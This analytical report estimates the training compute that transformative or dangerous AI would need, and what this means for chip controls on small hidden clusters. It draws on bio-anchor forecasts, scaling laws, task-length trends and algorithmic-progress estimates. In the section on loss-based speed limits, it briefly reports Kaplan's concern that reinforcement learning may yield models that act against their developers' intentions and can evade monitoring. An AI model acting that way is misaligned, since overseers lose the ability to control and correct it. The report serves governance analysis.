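The last anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but needs far fewer examples. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, enough to specify a brain that learns. If researchers could also specify a learning system with 7.5 × 10^8 adjustable numbers, they would need only a few billion examples to train it. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

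Cotra is sceptical of the genome anchor because nobody in 2020 knew how to build a network with so few parameters for so much computation. The same reasoning also implies that $2 million to $3 million would have paid for a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, yet several attempts had failed. Under her formula for ordinary networks, training such a model would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. She still gives the genome anchor a 10% weight, mainly as a clue to how much of a model's training has to use long horizons.

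### The combined estimate

| Anchor | Basis | Median with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computing up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
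| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The midpoint of Cotra's combined distribution is about 10^35 FLOP. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates hold 35% of the weight and the three possibilities with the highest hold another 35%, so the midpoint falls among the medium-horizon estimates. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, which reuses Cotra's distribution, implies the same figure. Davidson's median is 10^36 FLOP for AI that can do essentially every cognitive task as well as a professional, and he assumes this takes ten times as much compute as transformative AI.

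### How much of it a small cluster could reach

Very little of Cotra's distribution is within reach of a small cluster, partly because she removed the possibilities that need the least compute. The largest training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, cost about $1 million. She argues that if a run that size, or one a few orders of magnitude larger, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least made a great deal of money from something close to it. She therefore rules out everything below 10^23 FLOP and discounts everything between 10^23 and 10^27, with the discount shrinking as compute increases. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor, 10% of the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% of each of the others.

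Suppose again that the largest uncontrolled cluster has 2,500 H100s and can perform 10^25 FLOP. If each anchor is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 1% of the final distribution lies at or below 10^25 FLOP, mostly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Without the discount, the share would be about 4%.

The low probability for small clusters comes partly from biology and partly from Cotra's factor of 1,000 and her argument about what companies would have done. A small cluster could match the computing a brain does in a lifetime, but those two adjustments raise the estimate above what it could supply.

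The argument about companies is good evidence for methods they knew about, but it can't rule out an undiscovered algorithm like the one Byrnes expects. It also applies only to abilities that companies want to sell, and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon wouldn't necessarily have been profitable.

### Six years of better algorithms

Cotra's figures are for 2020 methods, and she expected better algorithms to lower them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a rate of algorithmic progress of 3x a year. Over six years, that rate reduces the compute requirement 729-fold, and a much more optimistic rate of 6x a year reduces it about 47,000-fold. The table applies both reductions to each median and gives the number of H100s that could finish the training run in 116 days.

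| Anchor | Median in 2026 at 3x a year | H100s needed | Median in 2026 at 6x a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,400 | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 50 |
| Short horizon | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.4 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 54,000 |
| Genome | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 1 billion | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 16 million |
| Medium horizon | 4 × 10^31 FLOP | 10 billion | 6 × 10^29 FLOP | 160 million |
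| Long horizon | 1.4 × 10^35 FLOP | 34 trillion | 2 × 10^33 FLOP | 540 billion |
| Combined | 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP | 34 billion | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 540 million |

Even at the faster rate, the combined median is about 7,000 times Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Training at that median would take 540 million H100s, about 36 times the world's stock at the start of 2026.

This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because no model has yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But 2026 models can do a lot for the compute used to train them. Astral Codex Ten notes that they could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to using between 7 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That whole range is at least 6,000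 times lower than the medium-horizon median, even though the medium horizon covers tasks that take hours and days.

The comparison is loose because a task's length is the time a person needs to do it, while Cotra's horizon is the time a model works before it gets useful feedback in training. A model can also do some tasks that take hours without being able to do everything a transformative model would have to do. Still, the most likely explanation is that the shortcuts work, and models can learn long tasks largely from short examples. That is a reason to move weight from the medium and long horizons to the short one.

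Cotra moved in that direction in 2022. She had come to think that automating most of AI research would be transformative enough, because the resulting systems could speed up everything else. She also thought short horizons might be enough to automate that research. Her median date moved earlier, to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten instead rules out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do tasks that take seconds and nobody has AGI. That seems premature, because the anchor describes a brain-sized model that would take 10^31 FLOP to train with 2020 methods. Even after adjusting for better methods since then, a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 falls short by a factor of 2 to 140.

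If the short-horizon anchor is right, the compute needed in 2026 is between 2 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. Even the lower figure would take 54,000 H100s four months. A project that size is hard to hide, so chip controls would still work well, though perhaps not for long. If the compute needed falls 6x a year from the lower figure, 2,500 H100s will be enough in under two years. If it falls 3x a year from the higher figure, that will take six and a half years.

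Better algorithms also make it more likely that a small cluster is already enough. With Cotra's original weights and the same rough bell curves, the probability that 2,500 H100s are enough rises from 1% in 2020 to about 8% in 2026 if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, and to about 15% if it improves 6x a year.

These shares are probably too high because they use the same rate of progress for every anchor. Cotra expected less room for improvement for anchors that already required little compute, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute note in a comparison of her inputs with other forecasts. With progress of 6x a year, for example, the lifetime anchor's median falls to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the computation Cotra thinks a brain performs as a person grows up.

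### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026, Cotra's date of about 2050 looked too late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, based on John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Her estimates of how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast chips would get cheaper were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

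Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something that doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten argues that the image task was easy and had little left to improve, while harder tasks leave room for much faster progress.

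Davidson's model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave a median date of 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's. When Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's model using Epoch AI's figures, the date moved to 2030.

Cotra's model gives a later date with some other inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. With the superforecasters' expectations for chip prices, spending and algorithms, the model gives only a 35% chance that somebody can afford the training run by 2070.

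All these dates are based on essentially the same estimate of the compute required, so an accurate date wouldn't show that the estimate is right. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only three years. Similarly, when Davidson lowered his median requirement by a factor of 100,000, to 10^31 FLOP, the date moved from 2043 to about 2034.

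Astral Codex Ten therefore says that the choice of horizon hardly matters on a scale that spans twelve orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but a regulator can't ignore a factor of 1,000, which is the difference between looking for 250 H100s and 250,000.

Cotra's formula also leaves out the possibility of using more compute to run a trained model. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems, where generating 100 solutions and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that using more compute to run models could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Large developers would gain most because they have many chips for running models, while a small hidden cluster would soon run short.

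### Whether the anchors set a limit

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason an artificial mind should need the same compute as a brain or evolution, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Brain-based forecasts also had a poor record. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

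According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate but has so far been wrong about the reason. AI kept improving through more compute and steadily better algorithms, and nothing since 2020 has been the break he seemed to expect. But his objection still applies to chip controls, because a new approach could cut the compute needed by a factor nobody can estimate beforehand, and a government might not hear of it in time.

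Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the report but still values it. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* uses the report to set limits on the date of transformative AI. He argues that if brute-force training of a brain-sized model would work, and somebody will be able to afford it this century, then transformative AI will probably arrive by then, perhaps through a cheaper method. Astral Codex Ten's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, notes that Cotra also saw the single huge training run partly as a useful upper bound, and thought transformative AI might well come from many interacting systems instead.

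A regulator deciding whether it is safe to ignore clusters of 2,500 chips needs a lower bound on the compute dangerous AI needs. The biological quantities don't provide one, because even if 10^35 FLOP is enough, 10^25 might be enough too. An upper bound is more useful for estimating how late AI could arrive.

Cotra argues that companies would already have built transformative AI if it were cheap, which is the closest her report comes to giving a lower bound. Each large training run that fails to produce transformative AI strengthens this argument. By 2026, developers had trained frontier models with around 10^26 FLOP, and none was transformative. The requirement with current methods is therefore probably above 10^26 FLOP, at least ten times what 2,500 H100s can do in 116 days. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed by 3x a year, they would eliminate a tenfold margin in about two years.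 A dangerous ability narrower than transformative AI may need less compute even with current methods.

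## Predicting the requirement from scaling laws

AI developers can predict how a large model will perform by training a series of smaller models, plotting their performance against size and extending the curve. The formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. Some researchers have extended these curves far beyond any real training run to estimate how much compute transformative AI would take.

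### What loss measures

Most scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

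Perplexity is another way to express the loss. It is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2. At that perplexity, the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law that became the standard one:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Hoffmann's team put E at about 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

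Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The scaling law predicts a loss of 1.94 for it, or 0.25 above the floor. With the best split between parameters and text, ten times as much compute shrinks that gap by about 30%.

### How long a model can pass for a person

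Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model could do a scientist's job. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) convert loss into how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to be sure that no person wrote it. They argue that if an expert still can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper by the model, the model is probably at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

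Suppose a judge reads one token at a time and starts out thinking that a human author and a model are equally likely. An ideal judge knows how probable each token would be from either author. The average evidence per token is then the gap between the model's loss and E, and reaching 90% confidence takes about 1.76 divided by that gap. Real people miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a slowdown factor:

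tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown ÷ (loss − E)

An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to tell Chinchilla's writing from a human's, and a person who is 50 times slower would need about 360. Larger models write text that is closer to human text, so they can pass for human over longer passages.

The same method applies to any task that consists of a sequence of choices. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster, the program will pass as human in almost any game, because few games last that long.

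To estimate training compute, Barnett and Besiroglu choose a length of text and a slowdown, work out the gap the model must reach, and use Hoffmann's formula to find the compute. They have no measurements of either input, so they average guesses by staff at Epoch AI. In the averaged guesses, the middle 70% of the probability runs from about 10 to 289 for the slowdown, and from about 3,100 tokens to 142,000 (roughly the length of a book) for the text. The table gives the training compute for the ends and the middle of both ranges.

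| Length of text the model must sustain | Judge 10 times slower than ideal | Judge 53 times slower | Judge 289 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 tokens | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 21,000 tokens | 7 × 10^39 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 142,000 tokens | 2 × 10^45 FLOP | 3 × 10^40 FLOP | 5 × 10^35 FLOP |

The middle estimate in the table, 10^35 FLOP, happens to match the midpoint of Cotra's estimates from biology. This agreement means little, because the table's estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^20. A cluster of 2,500 H100s could supply the lowest amount in under four months, while the highest is beyond any hardware that could be built.

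The range is wide because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Either doubling the length of text or halving the slowdown raises the required compute about 90-fold. Small errors in the scaling law matter too, since 10^35 FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. The middle estimate falls to 10^34 FLOP if ten times as much compute shrinks the gap by 32% instead of 30%, and rises to 2 × 10^36 FLOP if it shrinks the gap by 27%.

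Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to narrow the range. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, which would measure the slowdown. Researchers could also test the whole method on chess and Go, where they know how much compute it took to reach human level.

### Why the estimate is an upper bound

A model can do a job well without doing it as a person would. Go programs beat every human player, yet experts can easily tell their style from a person's. Imitating people almost perfectly should therefore be harder than matching their ability. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* thus presents the result as an upper bound on the difficulty of training a model that can think reliably over long texts, whatever method developers use.

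The bound is soft because it assumes that the scaling law holds far beyond the data it was fitted to, and that E is the true unpredictability of human writing. It also assumes that fooling the judge takes real competence. This last assumption is least convincing in the right-hand column of the table, where a judge who misses nearly all the evidence might accept a paper whose results are wrong.

Some of the probability fell on amounts of compute that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu, like Cotra, reduced the probability of amounts around 10^25 FLOP and below.

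### Task length and compute

Another approach extrapolates from what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares those lengths with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds that a model trained with ten times the compute can do tasks about five times as long. The post defines a weak superintelligence as a model that can do a task that would take a person 100 years, and the trend reaches that point at around 10^35 FLOP.

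This is the third method to give 10^35 FLOP, and it is no more reliable than the others. In a line fitted to only the four GPT models, task length grows 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If both lines start at about six minutes at 10^25 FLOP, this flatter line doesn't reach 100 years until 4 × 10^38 FLOP, over 4,000 times as much compute as for the steeper line.

Errors in measuring task length matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) finds in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the compute required only about threefold. However, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

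A more serious problem is that newer models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the trend attributed to compute also includes the gains from better algorithms. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. According to the post, its analysis can't separate the two effects, and release date predicts task length better than compute does.

According to the trend, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should be able to do tasks that take people about half an hour. By 2026, later models trained with about that much compute were completing tasks that take people hours. Anyone who had used the trend to decide which clusters were too small to matter would have set the limit too high.

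### Which loss is dangerous

A regulator could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know when the model becomes dangerous. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Pachocki says transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. Between GPT-3.5 and that level, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.2.

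Pachocki could link those abilities to a level of loss only after they had appeared. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Even scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* discusses. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than each wrong one. Its loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to the probabilities it gives particular wrong answers, and is even further from measuring whether it can help with a biological weapon.

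The rate at which loss falls can also change abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's level to 0.8 would have taken five years at the old rate, but takes under nine months at the new one.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and compute at once. OpenAI's chart can't settle the matter, because it plots loss against release date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead, which is also what a regulator would need.

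### Better data and reinforcement learning

A scaling law describes one training method and one body of text, so Hoffmann's constants apply only to the models and text his team used. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and text from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. A requirement calculated from an old law is therefore too high once developers have better text, even if the law was exactly right when it was fitted.

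Reinforcement learning breaks the link between loss and ability more directly, because pretraining loss describes the model before that stage begins. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's own index of overall ability. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
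|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and much of the 22-point improvement came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with hardly any change in loss.

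Ability can also lag behind improvements in loss. The loss of OpenAI's models fell suddenly in 2026, but two indices of overall ability showed no matching break in trend. METR's researchers suggest that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, though Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is still a hypothesis.

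*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that governments built many of their plans for regulating AI on the assumption that more pretraining leads to more capable models. Reinforcement learning weakens that assumption, but it still takes chips. It may use them less efficiently than pretraining does, because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time and the chips spend most of that time reading from memory. A commenter on the task-length post estimated that the chips would reach about 12% of their peak speed, compared with 40% in pretraining. At 12%, 2,500 H100s would perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 116 days, compared with 10^25 at 40%.

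### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as part of a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. One clear advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that a developer who uses better pretraining methods to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute still hits the limit.

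Kaplan welcomed the data and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also cheat by changing their training to worsen the measured loss without making the model worse. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

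Kaplan's third concern is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that he would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would not prevent. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of overall ability rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss could slow progress by half at most.

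Companies also measure loss on different texts and in different units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. A loss limit that applied to every company would therefore need a common test, and an inspector would need access to each model before post-training to run it. Companies that cooperate could give this access, but nobody can measure the loss of a model they don't know about, so finding a secret project would still depend on finding its chips.

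## How fast better algorithms lower the requirement

A hidden cluster becomes more useful each year even if its owners never add a chip, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training text. Forecasters often assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 or 6 each year, but some estimates are much higher. Over three years, the compute needed would fall 27-fold at a rate of 3x a year and 8,000-fold at 20x.

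### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute a developer would need to get the same result without it. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 5 × 10^24. The gain is 2, so a developer who needed 2,500 H100s to finish the run in 116 days now needs 1,250.

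*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find small efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and very occasionally large ones of about 10x. He also says that companies put the savings into smarter models. Gains multiply if the methods don't overlap, so a company that finds two small ones and a medium one in a year becomes nearly 3 times as efficient (1.2 × 1.2 × 2).

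Because companies reinvest the savings, their newest models usually combine better methods with more compute. Measuring algorithmic progress means separating the two.

### Progress at the frontier

The standard estimate of 3x a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which every parameter and every token counts for a little more each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This interval corresponds to a reduction of 1.8x to 5.3x a year.

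In a newsletter for Epoch AI, one of the paper's authors has since described a serious weakness in the calculation. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

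Loss also says little about post-training, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A single benchmark works only for a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. The team therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the fact that many models have taken several of them. They assumed that every score follows the same kind of formula:

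score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scale has no natural zero, so the team set zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

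To convert capability gains into equivalent increases in compute, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models to measure how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same. Within each generation, the models share a training method and differ mainly in size. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39. Frontier models were improving by about 0.30 a year beyond the gains from their growing compute. Getting that 0.30 from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so the team's central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6x a year.

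The estimate is very uncertain because it uses only four models from each Llama generation. The second generation alone gives 4x a year, and the third gives 20x. Across all three generations, the plausible range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

### Catching up

A hidden project may only have to repeat what a leading company did a year or two earlier, rather than advance the frontier, and the compute needed to repeat that work may fall faster.

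Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, estimated this catch-up rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of overall ability, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any model before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median rate was 16x a year. A weighted average, with weights based on Scher's own judgement, was 60x a year, which means the compute needed halved about every two months. Scher forecast a rate of about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

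The Epoch AI newsletter reviews estimates ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year and gives a best guess of 10x, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Gains of frontier models beyond those from compute | 6x | 1x to 50x |
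| Epoch AI newsletter | Judgement based on many studies | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a score someone has already reached | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x for the next year |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference is real. Developers who catch up can copy published methods and train on text written by stronger models, so their own runs need less compute partly because someone else has already done a larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such text, known as distilled models, from their 2025 calculation.

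The measured effect of better algorithms also depends on the level of ability that researchers choose as a target. The image-recognition study behind Cotra's forecast found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. Epoch AI points out that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early programs could reach it with a little more compute. With a hard enough target, better algorithms account for almost all of the progress, since early programs might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute. Dangerous capabilities are likely to be hard targets.

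Scher's approach is the most direct, but it uses few models per line, and companies often don't disclose their training compute. The Epoch AI newsletter mentions lines of this type that imply an implausible 30,000x progress a year. Newer models are also more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, so they may beat an older model on a test without being as useful outside it. Many also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lowers the training compute needed for a given score but increases the compute needed for each answer.

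A rate near 3x is less well established than it may look, because the estimates that support it don't measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 estimate based on loss, a guess by Amodei, and an estimate from the falling price of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

For a capability that a leading company has already reached, about 10x a year seems a more sensible planning figure than 3x. At 10x, 2,500 H100s could match the results of a 10^26 FLOP run a year later. For a capability that nobody has reached, the catch-up rates don't apply yet, so 3x to 10x is more reasonable.

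### Methods that only pay off in large runs

All these rates might overstate what a small cluster gains if the best new methods work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might give a gain of 1.1x in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4x in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

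In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training small transformers, the design nearly all LLMs use, and small LSTMs, the design transformers replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP and adding other improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000x, or 2.23x a year.

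Most of that total came from the switch to transformers and the better balance between parameters and training text that Hoffmann's team worked out in 2022. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Much of what looked like a steady discovery of better methods therefore came from companies applying these two earlier discoveries on more chips. A developer whose cluster stays the same size would not get that part of the gain.

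The evidence for this is thin. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across about six orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and post-training. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that models improved in the year before its publication even though training compute grew little. Methods that need ever larger training runs can't easily explain that improvement.

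Better data probably explains more of that improvement, and it helps small runs too. Patel and Han measured the gains from text and from model design at 10^19 FLOP. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. That is well below the central estimates for frontier models, as expected if small runs gain less, but the experiments covered only pretraining.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested individual methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5x. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking too much, rotary embeddings encode word order, and FlashAttention reduces slow memory traffic. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training.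 Josephson contrasts these results with gains of 10x to 50x from the transformer at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of all historical gains to methods that need a lot of compute. The 99% figure is a rough estimate from the literature, since the team tested only one size of model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The company would calculate a gain of 3.3x. To remove the benefit of scale, it should run the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25, the gain at constant scale is 2.5x. Davidson thinks scale has only a small effect on companies' own measurements, because they probably compare their methods every few months and training compute doesn't grow much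 in that time.

Davidson asks whether AI companies could keep improving quickly with a fixed stock of chips. A hidden cluster is a harder case, because it may be a hundred times smaller than theirs. But the clusters that matter to a regulator aren't tiny by the standards of these experiments. A cluster of 250 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 116 days. If the gain in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example rises steadily from 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP to 4x at 10^25, that cluster would gain about 3.1x, which is most of the benefit.

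Catch-up rates also avoid much of this problem because they come from smaller runs that developers completed. Scale dependence is therefore a reason to expect somewhat slower progress on small clusters, but only weak evidence that they will never catch up.

### How much compute a discovery takes

If algorithmic research needs a lot of compute, governments might be able to slow algorithmic progress by restricting chips. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the papers that introduced them to work out how much compute their experiments took.

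Many of these experiments took little compute. The models trained for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute to develop, because they produce mathematically identical results more efficiently and so can be checked without a full training run. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model over many chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

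Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for this kind of research.

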